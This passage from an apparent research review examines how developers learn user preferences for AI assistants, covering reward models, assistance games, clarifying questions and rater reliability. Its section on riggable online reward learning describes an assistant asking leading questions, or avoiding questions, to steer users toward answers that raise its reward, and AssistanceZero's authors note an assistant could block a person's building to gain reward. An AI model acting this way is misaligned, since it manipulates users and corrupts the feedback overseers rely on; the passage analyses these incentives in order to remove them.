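Most of the evidence so far concerns predicting one person's preferences from that person's answers. But a developer who trains a single model for millions of users has to decide how one person's answers should affect the model's behavior toward everyone else. In the GATE study, participants' yes/no judgments on the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77-to-23 split. A model that learned only the majority view would therefore often be wrong about individuals.

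Developers usually pool everyone's data and fit one reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user. The same problem arises if the developer has a judge label pairs from both users' transcripts but then removes the transcripts, so asking the questions achieves little.

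Answers can improve the average if the developer uses them before pooling the raters' choices. In the dinner example from the first section, pooled choices put the stew slightly ahead even though the curry was worth more on average. If the developer knows which diet each rater had in mind, the model can learn separately how much each group prefers its dish. The developer can then average the two groups' preferences, weighted by how common each diet is, which puts the curry ahead.

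This calculation needs reliable estimates of how strong each preference is. If 100 vegetarians all choose the curry over the stew, their choices can't show whether they value it 6 points more or 10. Asking what they would refuse to eat could help, though the developer would still have to turn the answers into numbers. Comparing strengths between people is also risky. The Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent choices as weak preferences, so a careless rater with strong views can look the same as a careful rater who hardly minds.

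The developer could also keep only what generalises, by turning some raters' answers into rules and testing whether each rule improves predictions for other people. This might keep "give the cooking time" and discard "avoid coriander". But a simple test would also discard "avoid meat", because that rule is wrong for most users. Rewriting it as "avoid meat if the user is vegetarian" keeps the information without applying it to everyone. CAPE's results suggest that general patterns are worth learning, since giving everyone the average user's preferences accounted for most of its score.

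The developer can also keep the differences and train a reward model that takes the answers as input along with the request and the reply. PReF similarly shares its base scores between users but gives each user separate weights. A vegetarian's answers then help the model serve other vegetarians without changing what it suggests to meat-eaters. But the trained model needs the same information about each new user, which it can get from a stored profile or by having the assistant ask whether they eat meat. Stored profiles raise privacy concerns because even a few answers can reveal more about a person than they intended.

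## Should asking be a labelling step or part of the assistant's job?

When asking is a labelling step, raters answer questions, and the developer fits a reward model to their answers and trains the policy against it. This learning ends before a user types a request such as "suggest a dinner". When asking is part of the assistant's job, the assistant starts each conversation unsure what the user wants and asks questions as it works.

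In theory, the second design can do everything the first can and more, but the largest experiment with it used an assistant that could not ask questions. The second design is also risky because, if the answers determine the assistant's reward, training can favour questions that push people towards a convenient answer.

### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

The second design is the assistance game mentioned in the first section, where only the person knows the shared goal. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set it out in *AssistanceZero*, the game has these parts:

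- a state s, which for a chatbot would be the conversation so far
- an action u by the person and an action a by the assistant at each step
- reward parameters θ, which encode the person's goal and have known starting probabilities
- a shared reward R(s, u, a; θ)
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person's policy, π_H(u | s, θ), depends on the goal. The assistant can't see the goal, so its policy, π_A(a | h), depends on the history h, meaning everything that both players have done so far. One total measures how well both of them do:

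J(π_H, π_A) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, u_t, a_t; θ)]

Asking a question is an action in this game, but it earns no reward by itself. Suppose the right dinner is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question delays the suggestion by one turn, which multiplies its reward by γ = 0.9. If two dinners are equally likely, suggesting one immediately earns 0.5 on average, while asking first earns 0.9. If the conversation has already made one dinner 95% likely, suggesting it immediately earns 0.95 on average, which is more than the 0.9 from asking first. This is the earlier value-of-information comparison, with the reward lost to delay counted against asking.

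To infer anything from what a person does, the assistant also needs a model that predicts how someone with each possible goal would act. A wrong model leads to wrong inferences. For example, if the model predicts that vegetarians always mention their diet, the assistant will treat every user who doesn't mention it as a meat-eater.

The definition assumes that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this assumption and has the person learn what they like by trying things. It points out that methods which treat people's choices as roughly optimal can then fail.

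### The case for asking during the work

Shah, Freire and colleagues argued for making asking part of the assistant's job in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described the alternative, a separate labelling step, as two modules, one that works out what the person wants and one that acts on the result. Making asking part of the assistant's job merges the two, so the assistant's plan can include questions to ask later.

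In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes 40 minutes, the filling takes 10, and Alice gets home in 40 (the times are invented). If the robot guesses the filling, the pie is ready 10 minutes after she arrives but has only a one-in-three chance of being the right one. If it waits to ask her before starting, she gets the right pie 50 minutes after she arrives. If it makes the crust first and asks about the filling when she comes in, she gets the right pie 10 minutes later. A system that must finish learning before it acts can't follow the last plan.

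Merging the modules also keeps the assistant from asking pointless questions. If a household robot's first task is to learn everything about its owner's preferences, it could reasonably ask when they eat dinner, but also what colour they would paint the house and where they would hide from invading Martians, because every answer provides information about θ. A robot that plans ahead can predict that Martians are unlikely to invade, and ask that question only if they do.

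The third advantage is that the assistant can learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas a two-module system couldn't use that observation until a later occasion.

In an interview with TalkRL, Shah said that alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem because the modules still don't share information. He and his colleagues also showed that a separate labelling step is a special case of making asking part of the assistant's job. If an assistance game requires all communication to come before any other action, it becomes ordinary reward learning. The best assistant without that restriction therefore does at least as well as the best one with it.

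That result concerns ideal assistants, and Shah said the paper didn't address how to build one. An exact solution requires keeping a probability for every goal the person might have and updating all of them after every action, which is computationally intractable for any realistic range of goals.

Asking only when the answer matters also produces less representative records. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are vegetarian, and 100 of them say so in their requests. The assistant has no reason to ask those 100 whether they eat meat, so it asks the other 900, and 100 say no. A developer who kept only the answers would put the share of vegetarians at 11% instead of 20%. A labelling step that asks everyone the same question would avoid this error.

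### Training GPT-3 to clarify vague questions

Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves afterwards. A model can therefore learn from ordinary labelled data to behave like the assistant in the second design. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) tried this in *Assistance with large language models*, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

The researchers started from a public dataset of vague factual questions, each matched with several clear questions that the person might have meant. For 611 of the vague questions, human labellers wrote a clarifying question and answered it once for each possible meaning, which gave 1,771 short dialogues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these dialogues and on 12,311 clear questions with direct answers. The model had to learn from the examples whether to ask or answer.

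When the researchers typed "Who invented computers?", the model asked whether they meant the first mechanical computer, the first electronic one, the transistor or the programming language. They replied that they meant the first digital computer, and the model named John V. Atanasoff.

The table shows the share of final answers that exactly matched a correct answer. Another copy of GPT-3, fine-tuned on the labellers' replies, simulated the user.

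| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.140 | 0.244 |
| Decides whether to ask | 0.161 | 0.242 |
| Same model, forced to ask every time | 0.166 | 0.205 |
| Decides, trained on only 611 clear questions | 0.131 | 0.167 |

Being able to ask raised the score on vague questions by 0.021, about a fifth of the gap between vague and clear questions for the model that never asks. The gain was small partly because the model answered 44.6% of the vague questions without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that it had seen too many direct answers in training, so they trained another version on only 611 of them. This version answered only 7.1% of the vague questions without asking, but it also asked about 12.2% of the clear ones, which the first version rarely did.

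The second version was much better at recognising vague questions, but it answered them less accurately than the model that never asked. It probably lost accuracy because it was trained on so few direct answers. STaR-GATE's results, described earlier, also showed that a model has to learn to use the user's replies as well as to ask questions.

This model imitates people who ask clarifying questions. It doesn't calculate probabilities for what the user wants or weigh the drawbacks of asking, so how often it asks depends on the mix of training examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that developers wouldn't know the right mix in real applications.

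### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to solve the assistance game itself. They built a simplified version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of nine materials or be empty. This allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

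PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could get more reward by stopping the person from building and then doing the work itself.

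The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and predicts which material belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then simulates different courses of action and uses these predictions to estimate how many points each would earn. The assistant can therefore start with work useful under nearly every plan, such as digging the foundation, and leave the decorations until the goal is clearer.

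Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated builder that imitated recorded human play. Working alone, the builder used 200 actions on average and completed 70.8% of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, it used 158 actions, and together they completed 79.8%. The assistant built 27% of the house. The best version of PPO only reduced the builder's actions to 191.

For the study with people, AssistanceZero was trained with a more realistic simulated builder, which combined imitation with planning. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in varying order. Participants had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared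 with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant.

These results show that an assistant can help real people while it is still working out their goal. They don't show that the second design is better than the first, because the study had no assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because raters would have had to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, without knowing what those actions led to. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak baseline, since it learned to help from only nine recorded sessions.

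AssistanceZero didn't ask its human partners anything either. It could only move, place blocks and break blocks, so it learned from watching people and from their corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This supports Shah's point about learning from behaviour, but it isn't evidence for his points about questions.

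Some older evidence suggests that asking can develop from the game alone. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained an agent together with another agent that knew the task. The first agent learned to seek information from the second without any demonstrations, but this was in a small grid world with very few possible goals.

### What a language model would need

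Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could use an assistance game to train a chatbot. The messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The developer would also need three things:

1. A large collection of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. Each description serves as θ.
2. A model of the person. This could be a language model that has instructions to act as someone with that task, perhaps with fine-tuning on real chats.
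3. A judge, which could be another language model that reads the description and decides whether the conversation completed the task.

For a coding assistant, a set of tests could replace both the description and the judge. Hiding some of the tests from the simulated user would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because its reward depends on the whole conversation and it can't see the description. But the tasks must be too complex to explain in one or two messages, or the assistant would have little left to ask about.

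Many of the training methods described earlier already have most of these parts, including STaR-GATE and the hidden-image-details method of Pranav M R and colleagues. The hidden-image-details method also worked with real people, so this part of the proposal has support beyond AssistanceZero.

The written descriptions may be the hardest part to get right. If a description says only "wants a dinner suggestion", the judge will accept the stew as readily as the curry, and asking about meat won't improve the assistant's score. The descriptions have to include the preferences that a good question would uncover, in roughly the proportions found among real users. Transcripts from a labelling step could supply these preferences. The first design would then provide the training goals for the second, so real people's answers would still influence the assistant even though it practises with simulated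 users.

### When the assistant can steer the answer

The main objection to learning and acting at the same time is that the assistant's own behaviour can affect what it learns. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the assistant to do task A or task B. The assistant earns 10 for doing A when the user wants A, 4 for doing B when the user wants B, and nothing for doing the wrong task.

A neutral question gets a truthful answer, so the assistant earns 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average. It could instead ask a leading question, such as "You'd like A, wouldn't you?" Suppose 90% of users agree, whatever they really want.

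| What the assistant does | Scored by the answer | Scored by the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the neutral question and follows the answer | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Asks the leading question and follows the answer | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Asks the leading question and always does A | 9.0 | 5.0 |

If the developer scores the assistant by what users say, the leading question scores 9.4 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4), and training will favour it. Measured by their true preferences, following those answers scores only 4.7. The answers carry no information, so the assistant would do slightly better to ignore them and always do A.

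Training would reward even a slight slant in the question's wording. If a share p of users say "A", scoring by the answer gives 4 + 6p, which is above 7 whenever p is above one half. Bose and colleagues' talkative simulated user, described earlier, was similarly easy to lead.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can change, on average, which goal it learns. The process here is riggable because the neutral question leads to goal A half the time and the leading question 90% of the time.

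Their running example is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. In the experiments, an agent on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The first parent it asked determined its goal, and until then it gave each career a 50% probability. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct one, but the father stood closer. The last column shows an agent whose goal was always the mother's answer, whether or not it asked her.

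| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Score by its learned goal | Score by the correct goal | Agent with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

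In the first row, the agent asked a question whose answer was already certain, because the money would count in full only after it heard "banker". In the second, it avoided asking because the answer would have left it with the less rewarding goal. An assistant with this fault might never ask about diet if vegetarian meals were harder for it to plan. These are toy experiments in which the agent could predict the answers. They show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it would affect a language model.

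### Removing the incentive

An assistance game avoids the problem in theory because the reward depends on θ, not on what the person says about it. Developers can do the same in training by writing down the simulated user's goal before the conversation starts and having the judge score the assistant only against that goal. The simulated user must also be as easily swayed by leading questions as a real person. Otherwise these questions won't lower the assistant's reward, and it won't learn to avoid them.

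With real users, developers don't know θ, so they can't score the assistant against it. They could ask people to record what they want before the assistant says anything, but participants in the GATE study overestimated how well they had described their tastes. Some conversations also change what people want, with good reason. A user who planned on stew may prefer the curry after learning that the stew takes three hours. Scoring by the earlier preference would penalise the assistant for providing useful information, while scoring by the later one would bring back the incentive to steer the user. Theory offers little help with this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preferences change over time, but not in response to earlier rounds of the game. The paper proves that without that restriction,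 there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the agent a counterfactual goal, the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written and put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written. For a chatbot, the default could be a neutral question with fixed wording. The developer would then score the assistant against the answer the user would have given to that question. That answer can only be estimated, for instance from similar users who were asked the same question. The default also has to be chosen well, because any slant in its wording would become part of the goal.

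Comparing overall shares of answers would reveal the leading question, because 90% of users say "A" to it and only 50% say "A" to the neutral one. But it can miss other kinds of manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip and can choose beforehand to be rewarded for its opponent's win. Each colour's win is still rewarded half the time, but the program can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. In the same way, a confusing question could make everyone who wants A say "B" and everyone who wants B say "A". The shares would stay at 50% even though every answer was wrong. To detect this, a developer would have to compare individual users' answers with their later choices.

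The first design offers a simpler protection. If the developer fixes the questions and collects the answers before training the policy, the policy can't influence the answers that determine its reward. This protection weakens when developers repeat the cycle, because raters then respond to the trained policy's output. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies. Fixed questions also rule out plans in which the assistant makes the crust first and asks about the filling later. And if the developer has misunderstood what people want, the mistake remains until the next round of labelling. Letting people correct the goal while the assistant is running would fix it sooner, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any learning process that people can modify this way will almost certainly be riggable.

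## How reliable are people's answers?

Even a neutral question can get an answer that misrepresents what the person wants. People make slips, answer without having an opinion, make up their minds while answering, or misunderstand the question. Collecting more answers corrects only for slips, so a developer who treats all four problems as random error will leave the other three uncorrected.

### Four ways an answer can go wrong

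People sometimes give the wrong answer by mistake, and sometimes answer when they have no preference. A vegetarian might accidentally tap "yes" when an assistant asks "Do you eat meat?" Another user, who has never cared whether a recipe numbers its steps, might pick an option only because the form requires one. Survey researchers call this lack of a preference a non-attitude.

Other questions make people work out an answer on the spot, which is called preference construction. For example, few users know how much longer they would cook for a better meal. They might sincerely say twenty minutes if they are picturing a weeknight and an hour if they are picturing guests.

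People can also misread a question. Someone who eats fish but no other animals may answer "no" to the question about meat. The assistant then leaves out fish dishes they would have enjoyed, because the user and the developer understood "meat" differently.

| Fault | When the same question comes back later | When the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person usually corrects it | The person usually corrects it |
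| No opinion | Answers split almost evenly | Answers split almost evenly |
| Preference construction | Answers vary, most of all on hard trade-offs | Answers move with whatever the wording brings to mind |
| Misreading | The person gives the same wrong answer | The answer changes if the new wording is clearer |

These patterns are only tendencies. Someone with no opinion who always picks the first option will look consistent until the developer changes the order of the options.

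### What repetition can and can't fix

Suppose people make mistakes in 20% of their answers, and each mistake is independent. If the developer asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two answers are wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). With five answers, this falls to 5.8%.

Repeating the question doesn't help with the user who eats fish, because they answer "no" every time. It can even make a non-attitude look like a preference. Three answers to a yes/no question always produce a majority, and someone who picks at random will give the same answer all three times in one case out of four.

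Asking more people doesn't remove a bias that they share. Suppose half of users want long replies and half want short ones, but the wording of a question leads one in five of those who want long replies to say "short". The developer will record that 60% of users want short replies. Asking 10,000 users will make the estimate very precise, but it will still be ten points too high.

### Do raters' scores reflect preferences at all?

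Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should establish how reliable raters' judgments are before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people can choose A over B but give B the higher score. This matters for preference data because developers collect both choices and scores.

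Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum by how much information they carry about what the rater values. Non-attitudes carry none, constructed preferences carry some because they show what the rater considered at that moment, and genuine preferences carry the most. The researchers treat measurement failures, such as a rater not reading the reply, as a separate category that requires a better form or better screening.

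A developer can locate a response on this spectrum by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these tests detects a rater who consistently misreads the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both will pass every test. The developer has to interview raters to find such differences, or check whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters.

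The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

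The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions are weak evidence about what raters were thinking. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no reason to care about the reply, and a careless click could produce the same scores. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

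The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
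| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

With the app, many people changed their scores, but the changes cancelled out and the average barely moved. A developer with enough raters could ignore these changes. With the reactor, one rater gave the first request 100 and the second 0, and the average moved by 15 points. More raters would only measure that shift in the average more precisely.

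Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so we can't tell from the data how much scores would have varied with identical wording. The reactor requests may also not be quite equivalent, because "ignoring alarms" in the first could sound more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

### Does filtering remove minority views?

A developer could drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of requests and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

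The 13.19-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, dropping either one changes the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The flipped labels come from simulations that drew five raters for each request. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two halves disagree, but that doesn't mean the consistent half is right.

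The measure of consistency is also flawed, because it doesn't compare repeated answers. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers divided the spread of the rater's scores on that theme by the spread expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 95 to a request for a named child's address. Both scores are sensible, but their wide spread within one theme can make the rater count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy request 90 can count as consistent.

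Filtering out inconsistent raters can remove legitimate minority views. Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65), so the filter mostly removes permissive raters. Some of them may be careless, but others may have thought about it and concluded that fewer requests are harmful. Age, sex, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude any of those groups in particular, though it can still underrepresent an opinion held across all of them.

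A fairer filter would drop only raters who contradict themselves on identical items. It would keep a permissive rater who gives the same low scores a week later. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown whether any of this filtering produces a better reward model.

### How often people change their minds

Studies of moral choices offer better evidence about repeated answers because the researchers repeated questions deliberately. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers included the same six pairs in every session, rearranging the patients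 and features so that people were less likely to recognise them.

In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

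Slips seem to explain little of this instability. After each choice, participants saw it restated in a window and could confirm it or go back. They went back in under 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. Some may have confirmed without reading, but careless participants would also have made mistakes on the easy pairs. Answers were less stable when participants responded more slowly and when they found the choice difficult, as preference construction would predict.

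A single error rate can't describe a person's reliability, because the same rater can be nearly perfect on one question and unreliable on the next. Unreliable answers cluster where the options are hard to weigh against each other. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some of this inconsistency, but only as random variation around fixed values, and the values themselves may be changing.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a larger group of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of kidney choices. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers also fitted a small model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 new pairs. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched,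 which random slips alone would not produce.

Some participants came to use fewer features in their decisions, while others varied without any clear direction. When a participant uses fewer features, the later answers may be the better guide if they have thought about the problem and settled on a simpler rule, but the earlier answers may be better if they are tired and ignoring half the features. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which has happened.

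The changes also made models trained on the answers less accurate. For people whose choices and decision rules were both unstable, the error rate in predicting their choices was 5% to 16% higher than for stable people, and it rose over time. If a developer collects answers once and uses them for years, the model's predictions will therefore get steadily worse for some people.

Interviews can reveal changes of mind that a record of choices would miss. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people to explain their decisions about which patients should receive a kidney. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. For two of them, the feature was whether a patient had dependents, and they changed their minds when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Asking why someone holds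 a preference can therefore lead them to drop it. This isn't necessarily a problem, because the view they reach after thinking may be the one they would stand by.

All of this evidence concerns a grave and unfamiliar decision. People's answers may be more consistent when they are asked whether they eat meat, and less consistent when they are asked which of two similar essays reads better.

### When adaptive questions do worse than random ones

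Changing preferences cause particular trouble for methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports simulations that compared such a method with random questions. The simulated people had preferences that settled only after several comparisons, used a decision rule that the method didn't account for, or gave noisy answers.

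When the options had only a few features, the adaptive method recovered well after a preference changed, becoming more accurate than asking random questions within a small number of comparisons. It also learned faster than asking random questions when there was a small amount of noise, but more slowly when preferences were unstable on a large scale.

In the dinner example, suppose a user's first few answers suggest that cooking time doesn't matter, so the assistant uses its remaining questions to ask about spices. After comparing several recipes, the user realises that they would never spend three hours on a weeknight meal, but none of the assistant's planned questions could reveal this. Randomly chosen questions would have returned to cooking time by chance.

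A developer could mix the two approaches by reserving a few questions for preferences the system has already inferred. Those questions would add little information if the person's tastes were fixed, so a rule based only on expected information gain would skip them.

### Helping people form a preference

If people often construct preferences while answering, an assistant could help them do it well. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that assistants should give this help, because most systems treat the user as an expert who can answer any question about their preferences. A first-time hiker who has never heard of lugs, for example, can't say how deep the lugs on a boot's sole should be.

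Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories of product features from economics. Users can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks. For experience features, such as the style of a neckline, they may need to see examples first. For credence features, they need an explanation. For example, a buyer can't choose between viscose and lyocell without knowing how the fabrics differ. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people.

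In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question about it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

This is good evidence that people often can't answer a bare question. It is weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because the researchers counted any written preference as success. They didn't check whether participants would give the same answer later or buy a sweater that matched it. Some may have written something because the form prompted them a second time, which would make the answer a non-attitude.

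The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model helps a simulated shopper find clothes, films or books. The shopper knows only some of their preferences at first and learns the others when the assistant asks the right question, shows a relevant example or gives an explanation. After up to five turns, the assistant recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then.

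Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but when it had to converse with the shopper, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in conversation in any of the three product categories. The failures occurred partly because reports left out or misstated features, and partly because the shopper learned too little from the conversation.

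An assistant that explains options to people can also shape what they want. If it shows three expensive boots and explains the benefits of deep lugs, the user may form a preference that other examples would not have produced. CoShop can't detect this because each simulated shopper has a fixed target item from the start, and the only preference they can form about a feature is the one that matches the target. A persuasive explanation therefore has the same effect as a neutral one. The simulated shoppers also never forget or revise a preference, which Saracay and colleagues describe as a simplification.

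An assistant can still offer examples despite this objection, because a user who buys boots without knowing about lugs has also had their choice shaped by whatever the shop displayed. For training data, measuring the examples' influence is more useful than withholding them. The developer can show different people different examples at random and check whether their stated preferences follow the examples. The record should also include what each person saw before answering, because a stated preference for deep lugs is weaker evidence if every example had them.

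### Ratings given after a question

If raters answer an assistant's questions and then judge its reply, the exchange itself may change their judgment. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, such as buying earbuds and finding a flat. Each scenario had three hard requirements, and each requirement came with a preference that a clarifying question could settle, for 18 questions in total. In one scenario, someone needs a smart lock within a week, and the question is whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it.

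Each participant worked through three scenarios. Half the participants answered two questions before each reply, and the other half got the reply straight away. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted each reply or marked the parts they wanted changed.

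| Reply | Accepted without questions | Accepted after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Breaks a requirement | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but didn't report trusting the assistant significantly more.

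Being asked questions did not significantly change whether participants noticed the errors. When the researchers explained each error at the end, participants said they had spotted it in 40% of cases with questions and 50% without. They had named the error in their written requests in 30% of cases with questions and 38% without. Both rates were lower with questions, but either difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

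The location of the error made a clearer difference. Participants accepted the reply 60% of the time when the error concerned the same part of the decision as one of the questions, and 43% of the time when it concerned the part that no question had covered. They named the error 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. People who had just discussed how to install the lock seem to have treated installation as settled and paid less attention to the delivery date.

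Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of the extra acceptance came from being asked questions and how much from getting a reply that suited the person. Participants who were asked questions got a reply that followed their answers, while the other group got a random option, so some of the extra acceptance is deserved. Requests for a different option for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

The effect on training data depends on what the rater compares. If both replies follow the same questions, a general tendency to accept replies should affect both and largely cancel out. In this experiment, acceptance rose by 15 points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones, so people told good replies from bad about as well as before. However, a rater could still miss an error on the point they had just discussed.

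The risk is greater with the double-turn labels described earlier, where people compare a direct answer with a reply that follows a clarifying question. The reply after a question could win partly because the rater feels understood and checks it less. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to overvalue asking. To prevent this, a developer could have someone else check whether the replies meet the hard requirements, and have the person who answered the questions judge only matters of taste.

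### What makes answers more reliable

The simplest remedy for non-attitudes is to let people say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The sweater study also supports offering a way out, since every participant chose at least once to ask for help instead of answering. But people can also use such an option to avoid thinking about a hard question. A developer could offer "I don't mind" and "I'd need to know more" as separate options, since the first is a usable answer and the second calls for an example or an explanation.

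Repeating items shows how much a rater's answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the earlier answer. In their example, repeating 5% of a $5,000 labelling job adds $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate consistency, but that is enough to identify only the least consistent raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. If they give the same answer on 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

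Developers can check raters without repeating questions by including golden questions, which have known answers. These are hard to find when people legitimately disagree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the pairs of replies for which an existing reward model's confidence is highest. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence.

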